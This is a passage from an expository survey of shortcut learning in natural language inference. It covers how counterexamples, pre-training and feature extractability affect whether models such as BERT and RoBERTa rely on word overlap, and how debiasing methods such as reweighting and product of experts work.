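Practitioners usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, because in-distribution accuracy hardly improves after that. Tu and colleagues found that BERT-base's accuracy on HANS and PAWS kept rising until about the tenth epoch. They also tracked the non-entailment pairs in MNLI with at least 80% word overlap. Accuracy on held-out pairs of this kind levelled off around epoch 10, compared with epoch 5 for all held-out pairs. The training loss on such pairs took more than 15 epochs to get close to zero.

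The loss function suggests why. For a single pair, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the score of the correct label is

∂L/∂z = p − 1,

where z is that score before the model converts its scores into probabilities, and p is the resulting probability. A pair with p = 0.99 therefore pulls on its score with a strength of 0.01, and a pair with p = 0.01 with a strength of 0.99. Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.01 on the 727 counterexamples and 0.99 on the other 392,000 or so pairs. The counterexamples' pulls add up to about 720 and the others' to about 3,920. Once the model reaches 0.999 on the other pairs, their total falls to about 392, and the counterexamples have the greater pull. Real training is messier, since pulls from different pairs can reinforce or cancel each other, but the sums show how rare examples can come to matter late in training.

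Tu and colleagues argue that researchers should not use in-distribution accuracy alone to decide when to stop training, because it levels off first. They used it to choose which version of each of their own models to keep, which may have lowered their own models' performance.

Bandel and colleagues compared models after one and six epochs of training on the lexical overlap part of HANS. The table gives the median of six runs for each half of that part and the mean of the two medians.

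| Model | HANS+ (1 → 6 epochs) | HANS− (1 → 6 epochs) | Mean (1 → 6 epochs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 97.3 → 62.0% | 3.6 → 43.5% | 50.5 → 52.8% |
| BERT-large | 91.1 → 82.6% | 27.6 → 68.0% | 59.4 → 75.3% |
| RoBERTa-base | 99.4 → 98.0% | 9.7 → 76.8% | 54.6 → 87.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.8 → 99.6% | 81.4 → 92.4% | 90.6 → 96.0% |

Reliance on the shortcut is accuracy on HANS+ minus accuracy on HANS−. With longer training, BERT-base's reliance fell from 93.7 to 18.5 points, but its mean accuracy rose by only about two points, so it had mostly learned to answer *entailment* less often. RoBERTa-base is a much better case for longer training, because it gained 67 points on HANS− and lost little more than one on HANS+. On held-out MNLI pairs, none of the four models gained more than 1.5 points.

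Rajaee and colleagues found a much smaller gain from longer training. Training for 20 epochs instead of three raised BERT-base's accuracy on HANS from 63.9% to 65.8%, which is within the variation between runs, and left RoBERTa-base's almost unchanged (73.3% and 73.0%). The gain may have been smaller partly because their BERT-base had less room to improve. After three epochs, it already scored slightly higher than Tu and colleagues' BERT-base did after up to 20.

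The training software also affects results. In *Generalization in NLI*, Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021) fine-tuned BERT-base with two training programs. The model averaged 54.0% on HANS with a widely used program and 69% with their own, after only four epochs, while its accuracy on MNLI was almost the same with both. This 15-point gap is larger than the gap between Tu and colleagues' 62.5% and the 53.8% that McCoy and colleagues had reported for the same model, so comparing those two figures is weak evidence about the effect of longer training. The rise from epoch to epoch within Tu and colleagues' own runs is better evidence. Bhargava and colleagues also conclude that better results on HANS require longer fine-tuning, and *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) mentions a significant improvement on HANS when BERT-base trains for more than ten epochs.

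An improvement late in training does not by itself show that counterexamples caused it. The removal experiment supports that explanation, because most of Tu and colleagues' models were still near chance after 20 epochs of fine-tuning without the high-overlap non-entailment pairs.

### Gains on the three HANS shortcuts

If models learn from counterexamples, they should do best on the parts of HANS for which MNLI has the most counterexamples. Tu and colleagues report that 85% of the 727 counterexamples involve lexical overlap, which leaves only about 110 for the subsequence and constituent shortcuts together. The table gives accuracy on each part of HANS. Its last two rows are for multi-task learning, in which a model also trains on other datasets.

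| Model | Lexical overlap | Constituent | Subsequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 75.8% | 59.1% | 52.7% |
| RoBERTa-base | 88.5% | 70.0% | 63.9% |
| BERT-base, multi-task | 89.5% | 61.9% | 53.1% |
| RoBERTa-base, multi-task | 90.3% | 64.8% | 63.5% |

BERT-base's results fit the prediction well. The model scores 26 points above chance on lexical overlap but less than three points above chance on subsequence. Multi-task learning adds nearly 14 points on lexical overlap, three on constituent and almost nothing on subsequence.

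Tu and colleagues also say that RoBERTa's larger pre-training helps mainly on lexical overlap, but their figures hardly support this. RoBERTa-base beats BERT-base by 12.7 points on lexical overlap, 10.9 on constituent and 11.2 on subsequence. The nearly equal gains on constituent and subsequence, which have so few counterexamples, could mean that RoBERTa needs very few or that its pre-training helps in some way that doesn't depend on them.

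### Multi-task learning

Tu and colleagues used multi-task learning to see whether a model could learn more from the same counterexamples. They fine-tuned one pre-trained network on several datasets at once, with a separate output layer for each. When the target task was paraphrase recognition on QQP, they added MNLI, HANS and SNLI, an earlier NLI corpus built much like MNLI. When the target was MNLI, they added SNLI, QQP and PAWS.

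BERT-base's accuracy on the Quora part of PAWS rose from 36.1% to 45.9%, and RoBERTa-base's from 42.6% to 51.7%. Both also improved on the Wikipedia part, by five and eight points, and neither lost accuracy on QQP. On HANS, BERT-base's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 68.2%, but RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large each scored slightly lower than before, within the variation between runs. Tu and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa was already learning well enough from the counterexamples in MNLI.

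The additional data might have helped only because it included diagnostic sets. To check this, the researchers left out one dataset at a time. BERT-base still scored 45.3% on PAWS without HANS and 42.3% without MNLI, so MNLI, an ordinary dataset, contributed more than HANS, a diagnostic one. They then deleted counterexamples from QQP and from MNLI, again using random deletions of the same size as controls.

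| Pairs removed from multi-task training | Accuracy on PAWS |
|---|---|
| None | 45.9% |
| 228 non-paraphrases with the same words, from QQP | 38.2% |
| 228 random pairs, from QQP | 44.3% |
| 727 non-entailment pairs with complete overlap, from MNLI | 44.3% |
| 727 random pairs, from MNLI | 45.0% |

Deleting the 228 counterexample pairs from QQP, just 0.06% of the target data, removed nearly four-fifths of the gain from multi-task learning, leaving it only about two points better than ordinary fine-tuning. This is more precise evidence for the coverage view than the MNLI experiment because so little data was deleted.

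The evidence on the other datasets is weaker. When Tu and colleagues deleted the 727 pairs from MNLI, the model still trained on the many counterexamples in HANS. When they left out HANS, the 727 pairs in MNLI remained. They don't report removing both, so counterexamples from the NLI data may have helped more than either test suggests.

It is also unclear how much the models learned about word order. About 31% of these PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so a model that answered *paraphrase* on a random 87% of pairs would score about 36%, and one that did so on 61% would score about 46%. BERT-base's improvement could therefore come entirely from answering *paraphrase* less often. Tu and colleagues report only overall accuracy, which can't show whether it did. Either way, most of the change depended on those 228 counterexamples.

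*Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes* (Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues, 2023) later tested a related method on other tasks. The researchers fine-tuned a model on a task while also training it to fill in hidden parts of that task's inputs, as in pre-training. They then measured accuracy on the group of examples the model handled worst. Without group labels, the second objective raised worst-group accuracy on a set of online comments from 51.6% to 58.3%, though with a spread of more than six points. On a set of bird photographs, it stayed at 80.1%. The method helped more consistently when they also restricted the activations in the layer that the two objectives share.

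Kulkarni and colleagues explain this with a small linear model that has two input features, a valid one and a shortcut. Training on the labels favours the shortcut because it is less noisy. The second objective is to reconstruct both features after the researchers have added further noise with variance σ². The best weight for reconstructing a feature is

w = m / (m + σ²),

where m is the feature's mean square. In their example m is 1.6 for the valid feature and 1.1 for the shortcut, and σ² is 1, so the weights are about 0.62 and 0.52. Reconstruction thus favours the valid feature, but this only matters if the shared layer is too limited to give both features as much weight as they need.

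This explanation differs from Tu and colleagues' because reconstruction uses no labels, so it doesn't depend on counterexamples. If it also held for language models, training on a second task would work partly by changing a model's inductive bias. But 10% of the linear model's training examples were counterexamples, and Kulkarni and colleagues did not test it without any. The explanation also requires the shortcut to be less noisy than the valid feature, and nobody has shown that this is true of word overlap in NLI.

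### More varied data

Based on the coverage view, Tu and colleagues recommend making training data more varied, either by changing how crowdworkers produce examples or by having people help create new ones. They prefer this to methods that require researchers to know the shortcut in advance. But they think true extrapolation would need additional inductive bias or new learning algorithms. They cite a system that learns rules by writing small programs as an example of added inductive bias, and invariant risk minimisation as an example of a new learning algorithm. Invariant risk minimisation looks for features whose relation to the label stays the same across different sources of data.

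*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) compares non-entailment pairs from HANS with held-out MNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise. Models fine-tuned on MNLI scored 56.2% on the HANS pairs and 93.6% on the MNLI pairs. The paper points out that HANS requires an understanding of passives and of words such as "probably", which are rare in MNLI. On this reading, the training data must include different grammatical constructions as well as pairs with high overlap but no entailment.

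But the two groups also differ in word overlap, which is always complete in HANS. When Rajaee and colleagues tested BERT on SNLI, it got 83.0% of non-entailment pairs right when overlap was at least 80% but not complete, and 13.3% when it was complete. Even one word in the hypothesis that isn't in the premise may make a pair much easier, so unfamiliar grammar probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

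Adding counterexamples may also have narrower effects than the recommendation suggests. *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (2020) reports simulations in which models were trained on data containing both a shortcut (a "weak" feature) and a valid rule (a "strong" feature). Adding counterexamples improved accuracy on similar examples. But with fewer than 100,000 of them, models still failed on examples that contained only the strong feature. They had learned where the shortcut fails, but not to rely on the valid rule. This resembles BERT's failure on withheld passives in McCoy and colleagues' experiments, though it fits less well with BERT's success on withheld opening adverbs.

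The balance of examples can matter as much as their presence. Bhargava and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large mainly on MNLI pairs to which an earlier version of the model had given low confidence. With about a quarter of the training data, it did well on both MNLI and HANS. When they added another 13%, it lost its accuracy on HANS, even though it still had all the earlier examples. They found no subset that gave BERT-base good results on both.

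Results from more recent models provide some support for the recommendation. *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (2025) covers commercial models that users can fine-tune only by supplying data. Fine-tuning improved their in-distribution accuracy but greatly reduced their accuracy on other NLI datasets. Choosing more complex training examples improved results on the difficult datasets. Examples written by a language model helped mostly on the easier ones, unless the researchers asked the model for more complex examples. Choosing better data still helps, but these results don't show whether the models can handle patterns absent from the data.

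### The removal test on newer models

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an exact repeat of Tu and colleagues' removal experiment on newer models. The closest experiment, in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, used Llama-2-7B, which has about twenty times as many parameters as RoBERTa-large. The researchers selected up to 73,080 machine-written NLI pairs so that every entailment pair had complete word overlap and no other pair did. After fine-tuning on this set, Llama's accuracy on the lexical overlap part of HANS− fell towards zero. In most versions of the experiment, the model had already trained on MNLI, so having seen the counterexamples there did not prevent the drop.

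The result shows that a larger model can adopt the overlap shortcut when its latest training data contain no counterexamples. But the researchers had also made the shortcut far more useful than it is in MNLI. By their count, only 1.6% of MNLI's entailment pairs have complete overlap, compared with 100% in the selected set. The model could label every pair in that set correctly by checking overlap alone. To repeat the original test, researchers would have to delete the high-overlap non-entailment pairs from MNLI, leave its entailment pairs unchanged, and compare the outcome with that of deleting the same number of pairs at random.

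## The view that pre-training decides which rule a model extends

On the pre-training view, which rule a fine-tuned model extends depends on its inductive bias, and enough pre-training can produce a bias towards the correct rule even without counterexamples in the fine-tuning data. The coverage view is that a model fine-tuned on such data will usually fall back on the shortcut.

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, start from the point that any finite training set is consistent with infinitely many rules. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives an example. Suppose a learner sees every string of zeros and ones up to four characters long, and the correct rule accepts strings of one or more zeros followed by the same number of ones. Only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that accepts just those two strings fits all the data but wrongly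 rejects 000111. Listing two strings may also be simpler than stating the general rule, so a learner that prefers simple rules could end up with the wrong one.

A network's design can make it favor some rules over others. Warstadt and colleagues argue that pre-training can do the same, because it sets the weights from which fine-tuning starts and so makes some rules easier to learn.

### Training data that fit two rules

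Warstadt and colleagues built the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS) to find out which rules RoBERTa prefers. It contains twenty tasks in which a model sorts sentences into two classes. In each task, a linguistic rule and a surface rule give the same label on every training sentence and opposite labels on every test sentence.

The four linguistic features are whether a sentence has an irregular past-tense verb, whether it has an adjective, whether its main verb ends in "-ing", and whether it is built like "Sue is eager to sleep" (where Sue is the one who is eager) or like "Sue is likely to sleep". The five surface features are whether the sentence starts with "the", whether it contains "the", whether "the" comes before "a", whether the sentence is longer than a certain length, and whether it is in title case. Pairing each linguistic feature with each surface feature gives the twenty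 tasks.

One task pairs the "-ing" feature with the presence of "the":

| Use | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" | Contains "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | yes | yes |
| Training | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | no | no |
| Test | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. | yes | no |
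| Test | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | no | yes |

A model can label both training sentences correctly by looking for "the". Looking for "-ing" would not work, because each sentence has exactly one "-ing" verb and the model must determine whether it is the main verb. The test sentences come from different templates, which makes it harder to succeed by memorising a position. In these examples, the main verb is the first verb in the training sentences and the last verb in the test sentences.

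Warstadt and colleagues measure a model's preference with the *linguistic bias score*, which is the Matthews correlation between the model's answers on the test sentences and the labels that the linguistic rule gives:

LBS = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

TP and TN are the numbers of sentences the model correctly labels positive and negative, and FP and FN are the numbers it wrongly labels positive and negative. If the model follows the linguistic rule on 40 of 50 positive sentences and 40 of 50 negative ones, the score is (1,600 − 100)/2,500 = 0.6. A score of 1 means the model always follows the linguistic rule, −1 means it always follows the surface rule, and 0 means it has no overall preference. By the usual convention, a model that gives every sentence the same label also scores 0, so a model can't do well just by changing how often it gives each answer, as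 it can on HANS−.

A preference means little if the model can't detect one of the two features. The researchers therefore added a control task for each of the nine features, in which only that feature predicts the label. If a model scored below 0.7 on a control, they discarded its results on the ambiguous tasks that used the same feature.

### Small doses of disambiguating data

Warstadt and colleagues pre-trained twelve RoBERTa models from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words from Wikipedia and self-published books. They compared these with the public RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was pre-trained on about 30 billion words.

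In some runs, they replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with sentences that fit only the linguistic rule. Each task had about 10,000 training sentences, so the model saw 10, 30 or 100 counterexamples to the surface rule. One counterexample is the "hating" sentence from the table, changed to end in "some vase" but still labeled positive.

| Words of pre-training | Preference with fully ambiguous data | Disambiguating data at which the linguistic rule overtakes |
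|---|---|---|
| 1 million | surface | change still incomplete at 1% |
| 10 million | surface | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | surface | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | surface | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion (RoBERTa-base) | linguistic overall, but often surface | change already under way at 0% |

RoBERTa-base's results with fully ambiguous data are the strongest evidence here against a strict coverage view. The labelled data did not favour the linguistic rule, yet the model often applied it to sentences on which the rules disagreed. Even when the presence of "the" predicted the label perfectly, RoBERTa-base usually relied on the linguistic feature, which none of the other models did.

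The outcome also depends on the competing rule. Most of the models, including those with little pre-training, relied on the linguistic feature rather than sentence length. They relied on title case much more than on length. When title case competed with irregular verbs, RoBERTa-base needed 10 counterexamples to follow the linguistic rule reliably, and the 100-million-word and 1-billion-word models needed 100. The 1-million-word models never followed the linguistic rule, although they eventually stopped following the surface one.

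The effect may not come from the amount of text alone. RoBERTa-base's pre-training also included news and web pages, and the researchers allowed smaller networks for the smaller collections. The comparison between 1 billion and 30 billion words also includes only one model trained on 30 billion.

### Representing a feature and preferring it

Most models did almost perfectly on the control tasks, but those pre-trained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on the adjective task and the "eager" and "likely" task. So a model pre-trained on 10 million words can recognise an "-ing" main verb in unfamiliar templates when nothing else predicts the label, but it tends to rely on "the" when that word also predicts the label.

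Warstadt and colleagues conclude that models learn to represent linguistic features fairly early in pre-training and spend most of the remaining text learning to prefer them. This could explain why BERT fails on HANS. Other researchers have recovered who did what to whom from BERT's internal representations with over 90% accuracy, so it may have the information but not use it.

But MSGS is much simpler than NLI. Whether one sentence entails another can depend on grammar, word meaning and general knowledge at once, and Warstadt and colleagues expect a model to need more pre-training before it prefers a feature this complex. They note that RoBERTa-base still adopts shortcuts on NLI despite its linguistic bias on MSGS.

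Later results make the role of the amount of pre-training data less clear. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) describes a competition that limited most entrants to 100 million words of pre-training data. The organisers used some of the MSGS tasks as a hidden test. Llama 2 70B, pre-trained on 2 trillion tokens, averaged 0.26 on these tasks, and RoBERTa-base averaged 0.24. The entry ELC-BERT reached 0.47 after pre-training on 100 million words.

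These averages probably overstate all three models' linguistic bias. *Linguistic Structure Induction from Language Models* (2024) describes the BabyLM selection as five control tasks and six ambiguous ones. If the averages cover all eleven tasks and the models scored close to 1 on the controls, the averages on the ambiguous tasks alone would be about −0.36 for Llama 2, −0.39 for RoBERTa-base and 0.03 for ELC-BERT. If so, Llama 2 showed no linguistic bias despite training on vastly more text than ELC-BERT, which came closer to showing one. The figure for RoBERTa-base is also hard to reconcile with the original study, but the two sets of results aren't directly comparable because the six tasks leave out sentence length and title case.

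### Predicting which feature a model will use

The amount of pre-training only crudely predicts which rule a model extends, since a model can follow the correct rule on one task and the shortcut on another. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) propose that the feature a model uses depends on both how easily it can extract the correct feature compared with the shortcut and how many counterexamples the fine-tuning data contain.

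They measure ease of extraction by *minimum description length* (MDL), the number of bits needed to transmit a feature's labels to someone who already has the model's representations of the inputs. The labels go in successive blocks, and a classifier trained on the earlier blocks predicts the next one. The total is

MDL = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ),

where p(yᵢ) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label before seeing it. A probability of 0.5 costs one bit and a probability of 0.99 costs about 0.014 bits, so a feature that the classifier learns quickly has a low MDL. Lovering and colleagues divide the shortcut's MDL by that of the correct feature. A ratio above 1 means that the correct feature is the easier one to extract.

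They first trained a small network on sequences of ten numbers, where the shortcut was to check for a 2. When the correct rule was whether the sequence contained a 1, the ratio was about 1.3, and the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training sequences were counterexamples. When the correct rule was whether the first and last numbers matched, the ratio was 0.001, and the network kept using the shortcut even when a large share of the training data contradicted it.

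The researchers then fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2 to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using twenty pairs that each combined a correct feature with a shortcut. In one pair, the correct feature is that the verb agrees with its subject, and the shortcut is that the noun just before the verb is singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. Changing "wound" to "wounds" makes the sentence ungrammatical but leaves "lawyer" singular, so the new sentence is a counterexample to the shortcut.

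For each pair, Lovering and colleagues found the smallest share of counterexamples in the training data at which the model became almost perfect. The easier the correct feature was to extract, the smaller this share tended to be. The rank correlation between the ratio and the share was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2, where −1 would mean a perfect inverse ordering. The models used the correct feature even without counterexamples when it was easier to extract than the shortcut.

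The predictor closely resembles the outcome, which makes the correlation less surprising. For the language tasks, the researchers estimated the correct feature's MDL by training all the model's weights to distinguish counterexamples from sentences with both features. A model that learns this distinction quickly will need few counterexamples during fine-tuning. The ratio may still be useful for prediction, but it doesn't explain why one feature is easier to learn than another. Lovering and colleagues also say they have not shown that ease of extraction causes a model to use a feature.

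Experiments that directly vary how easily features can be extracted provide better evidence that this ease affects which features a network uses. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, generated data with a shortcut and a more reliable "core" feature, and varied how strongly each appeared in the input. When the shortcut's signal was strong enough, networks relied on it too much, even though the core feature predicted the label better. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used images in which two features predicted the label equally well. Their networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. A simple classifier could also read colour most easily from the untrained networks, followed by shape and then texture. Both studies support the link between ease of extraction and use, but neither involved language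 pre-training, so they don't show that pre-training on text makes the right features easy to extract.

### The same test with rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with rewards instead of labels. They fine-tuned GPT-2 with proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to continue film reviews. The model received a high reward for positive text if the prompt had a certain feature, and for negative text if it did not. In one task, the feature was a rating above 6 out of 10 at the start of the prompt, and the shortcut was the word "review" in front of the rating.

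Without counterexamples in its training prompts, GPT-2 got higher rewards on prompts with only one of the two features if the correct feature was relatively easy to extract. It needed more counterexamples when the correct feature was harder to extract. To get a high reward on prompts with only the shortcut, GPT-2 needed counterexamples in 1% of the training prompts for one task, 5% for the rating task and 50% for a task based on counting white space.

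Results were mixed on prompts with the correct feature and no shortcut, a combination that never occurred in training. More counterexamples helped on the rating task but not reliably on the others. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to treat each kind of training prompt separately. It would then know where the shortcut fails without having learned the correct rule, much like the models in the simulations of *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*

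The researchers dropped runs in which the model failed to earn a high reward on prompts with neither feature, and they tested only one shortcut at a time. They warn against assuming that the same holds for the most capable models.

### Where the overlap bias comes from

Pre-training might also be the source of BERT's preference for word overlap. Rajaee and colleagues checked this by testing BERT on NLI before any fine-tuning. They put each premise and hypothesis into a template with a missing word between them, then compared the probabilities BERT gave to "yes" (*entailment*), "maybe" (*neutral*) and "no" (*contradiction*) as that word.

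They then fine-tuned BERT in the same format on small sets of labelled examples. In a second version, they drew the examples of each label evenly from four bands of word overlap, one of which was complete overlap. K sets the number of examples.

| K | HANS+ | HANS− | HANS+ (balanced) | HANS− (balanced) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.5% | 53.1% | – | – |
| 16 | 73.2% | 34.4% | 95.6% | 9.3% |
| 32 | 98.3% | 3.3% | 82.2% | 21.5% |
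| 64 | 99.4% | 1.1% | 69.8% | 35.1% |
| 512 | 100% | 0.1% | 86.8% | 15.8% |

Without fine-tuning, BERT did about equally well on both halves of HANS. A gap appeared at K = 16, and by K = 32 BERT answered *entailment* almost every time. Rajaee and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from fine-tuning, not pre-training.

The result without fine-tuning is hard to interpret, however, because BERT could barely do the task. It scored 42.0% on held-out MNLI pairs, where chance is about a third. All HANS pairs have complete overlap, so the test can't show whether BERT would have answered "yes" less often on pairs with less overlap. The even split may also depend on the set-up, since *Pathologies of Pre-trained Language Models in Few-shot Fine-tuning* (2022) found that BERT and RoBERTa without fine-tuning tend to give nearly every example in a dataset the same label.

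BERT learns the bias so quickly that it seems to have been already disposed to learn it. By McCoy and colleagues' counts, a random sample of a hundred MNLI pairs would contain, on average, fewer than one pair with complete overlap. If Rajaee and colleagues' small unbalanced sets were typical of MNLI, BERT must have learned to link overlap with entailment mainly from pairs with partial overlap and then extended the link to complete overlap. That would itself be extrapolation, though of the wrong rule. Pre-training may therefore make the overlap rule easy for BERT to learn without biasing its answers toward that rule beforehand.

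The results from the balanced sets support the same conclusion. These sets contain counterexamples, and overlap no longer predicts the label, but BERT still scored 71 points higher on HANS+ than on HANS− at K = 512. This counts against a simple version of the coverage view, in which counterexamples are enough to remove the bias. However, the scores vary by more than ten points between runs at several set sizes, and a few hundred examples are very few for learning NLI.

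### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the same design to a newer model in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 200 ambiguous arithmetic examples. In one, the inputs are 8 and 12 and the answer is 10, which a model can get by adding 2 to the first number or subtracting 2 from the second. For inputs of 17 and 5, the two rules give 19 and 3. On test items where the rules give different answers, Llama followed the first-number rule 65.3% of the time and the second-number rule 34.7% of the time. So it did not consistently follow either of these simple rules, both of which fit its training data.

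Gao and colleagues could train the model to follow either rule without adding an example that distinguished the two. They made two extra versions of each training example, one opening with a correct statement of which number mattered and the other with a misleading statement. Training lowered the loss on the ordinary examples and on those with the correct statement, and raised it on those with the misleading one. The model then followed the chosen rule on 96.3% to 100% of test items, with no statement in the test prompt. Just putting the correct statement before each training example gave only 54.2% for the first-number rule and 51.6% for the second. The labelled examples were as ambiguous as before, but the statements gave the model new information, so pre-training alone did not decide which rule the model followed. Pre-training presumably did enable the model to understand the statements.

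Chance can also decide which of two rules a model learns. To turn "The dog that can swim will bark" into a question, English moves the auxiliary verb of the main clause ("Will the dog that can swim bark?"). A model that has seen only simpler sentences could instead learn to move whichever auxiliary comes first. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports training small language models from scratch on data of this kind with 80 random seeds. On sentences where the two rules give different results, models tended to score near either 0% or 100%. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) finds the same two clusters among 79 models, all with perfect accuracy on sentences like those in training. Several runs could therefore average 50% without any one model scoring near 50%, which is a reason for caution about average scores on MSGS and HANS.

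The variety of the training data can matter too. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), each word-like token always played the same role during training, and the test reversed the roles. Models trained with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, while models with larger vocabularies passed. This is evidence for extrapolation, but the improvement came from the task's own training data, as the coverage view would predict, although here the data contained no counterexamples to the shortcut.

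### Where the two views conflict

The views differ on what happens when there are no counterexamples. Tu and colleagues' removal experiment suggests that standard fine-tuning then leads most models to the shortcut. This isn't true in general, since some models in the MSGS and grammaticality experiments relied on the correct feature without any labelled evidence for it. The conclusion may still hold for word overlap in NLI, where overlap is easy to detect and entailment is hard.

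On both views, a small number of counterexamples can have a large effect, and pre-training makes them more effective. Counterexamples make up 0.19% of MNLI, which is between the proportions of 0.1% and 0.3% at which the 1-billion-word models changed preference on MSGS. The comparison is loose because the surface rule in MSGS applies to every training sentence, while only a small share of MNLI pairs have complete overlap.

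The kind of fine-tuning a model received before the test may matter too, not only the amount of pre-training. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023), when the NLI examples in the prompt were ambiguous, the original GPT-3 tended to follow shallow features such as lexical overlap, while an instruction-tuned version tended to follow entailment.

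A direct test would combine the methods of Lovering and Tu. Researchers could measure how easily several models extract entailment relative to word overlap, delete the counterexamples from MNLI, and fine-tune each model on the remainder. If pre-training decides the outcome, the models that extract entailment most easily relative to overlap should still do well on both halves of HANS, whereas all the models should fall to chance if the limit is what the fine-tuning data cover.

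## How debiasing methods change training

Debiasing methods give rare counterexamples more influence in training or weaken the correlation that makes the shortcut useful. Some change the loss, some add a second round of training, and others change the dataset.

### Obtaining a weak model

Most of the methods first identify which training pairs a shortcut can solve. They do this with a *weak model*, a deliberately limited model that captures the shortcut. If the weak model gives the correct label a high probability, the shortcut is probably enough to solve that pair. If it gives a wrong label a high probability, the pair may be a counterexample to the shortcut.

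Researchers who know the shortcut can build it into the weak model by hand. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) uses a linear classifier with five features. Three are whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise, whether all its words occur in the premise, and what share of them do. The other two measure how close the words of the two sentences are in meaning. The classifier must give *neutral* and *contradiction* equal probability, so it only separates entailment from non-entailment.

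*Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) compared three weak models on MNLI. A BERT model that read only the hypothesis scored 52.5%. A model that added up the word vectors of each sentence, ignoring word order, scored 66.1%, and one that used hand-written features for shared words, negation and sentence length scored 65.4%. Always giving the most frequent label would have scored 35.4%, so each kind of partial information about a sentence pair helps considerably in predicting its label.

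When the shortcut is unknown, researchers can limit the weak model's training or its size instead. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) limited its training in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*. They added a number to 30% of the hypotheses in MNLI, and in one version the number matched the correct label nine times out of ten. Early in training, BERT was almost always right on test pairs where the number matched the label and almost always wrong where it did not, because it had learned the artificial shortcut before much else.

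They therefore fine-tuned a copy of BERT on just 2,000 MNLI examples for three epochs and used it to score the remaining training pairs. The repeated passes matter because, after a single pass through 5,000 examples, the model gave most of its chosen labels a probability of only about 0.4, which does little to separate easy pairs from hard ones. Ten weak models trained on different samples all scored 79% to 85% on held-out pairs that overlap features alone could solve, and 56% to 59% on the others.

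Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) limited the model's size in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*. They fine-tuned TinyBERT, a two-layer network with about 4 million parameters, on all of MNLI, and it reached 67% accuracy. They read 1,000 training pairs on which it had been confidently wrong. In 43%, it had answered *contradiction* and the hypothesis contained a negation. In another 43%, it had answered *entailment* and the two sentences shared at least five words. TinyBERT had learned these two well-known shortcuts without anyone specifying them, and it may have learned others. Sanh and colleagues noticed, for instance, that it often answered *contradiction* when the hypothesis contained words such as "dull" or "boring".

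These approaches do not require researchers to name the shortcut, but they assume that it is easier to learn than the task, so they would miss a shortcut that only a large, fully trained model could learn.

### Reweighting

The simplest use of the weak model is to give less weight to the pairs it solves. If bᵢ is the probability that it gives to the correct label of pair i, the loss becomes

L = −(1/N) Σ (1 − bᵢ) log p(yᵢ | xᵢ).

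A pair with bᵢ = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.1, and a pair with bᵢ = 0.05 gets a weight of 0.95. The weights stay the same throughout training.

Reweighting works poorly when the weak model is about equally unsure of every pair. Clark and colleagues showed this by adding a token to MNLI hypotheses that named the correct label only 3% of the time. A model could use the token to rule out one of the three labels, so the weak model gave the correct label a probability of about 0.5 on almost every pair, and the weights were nearly equal. On a test with random tokens, a recurrent network scored 68.1% after standard training and 70.4% after reweighting. A product of experts, which uses all the weak model's probabilities, scored 77.3%, close to the 78.9% of a network trained with random tokens.

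### Product of experts

A *product of experts* multiplies the probabilities of two models. If p is the main model's distribution over the labels and b is the weak model's, the combined distribution is

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b).

The researchers compute the cross-entropy loss on p̂ and update only the main model, keeping the already trained weak model fixed. At test time, they use the main model alone. He and colleagues' method, *residual fitting*, adds the two models' scores before the softmax, which is equivalent. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2020) instead train both models together in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*.

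Clark and colleagues justify the product with Bayes' rule. Suppose the information in a pair could be split into the shortcut's features and everything else, and the two parts were independent given the label. If the labels were also equally common, the correct label distribution would be proportional to the product of the distributions each part implies on its own. The weak model already supplies the shortcut's distribution, so the main model can lower the loss most by supplying the other one.

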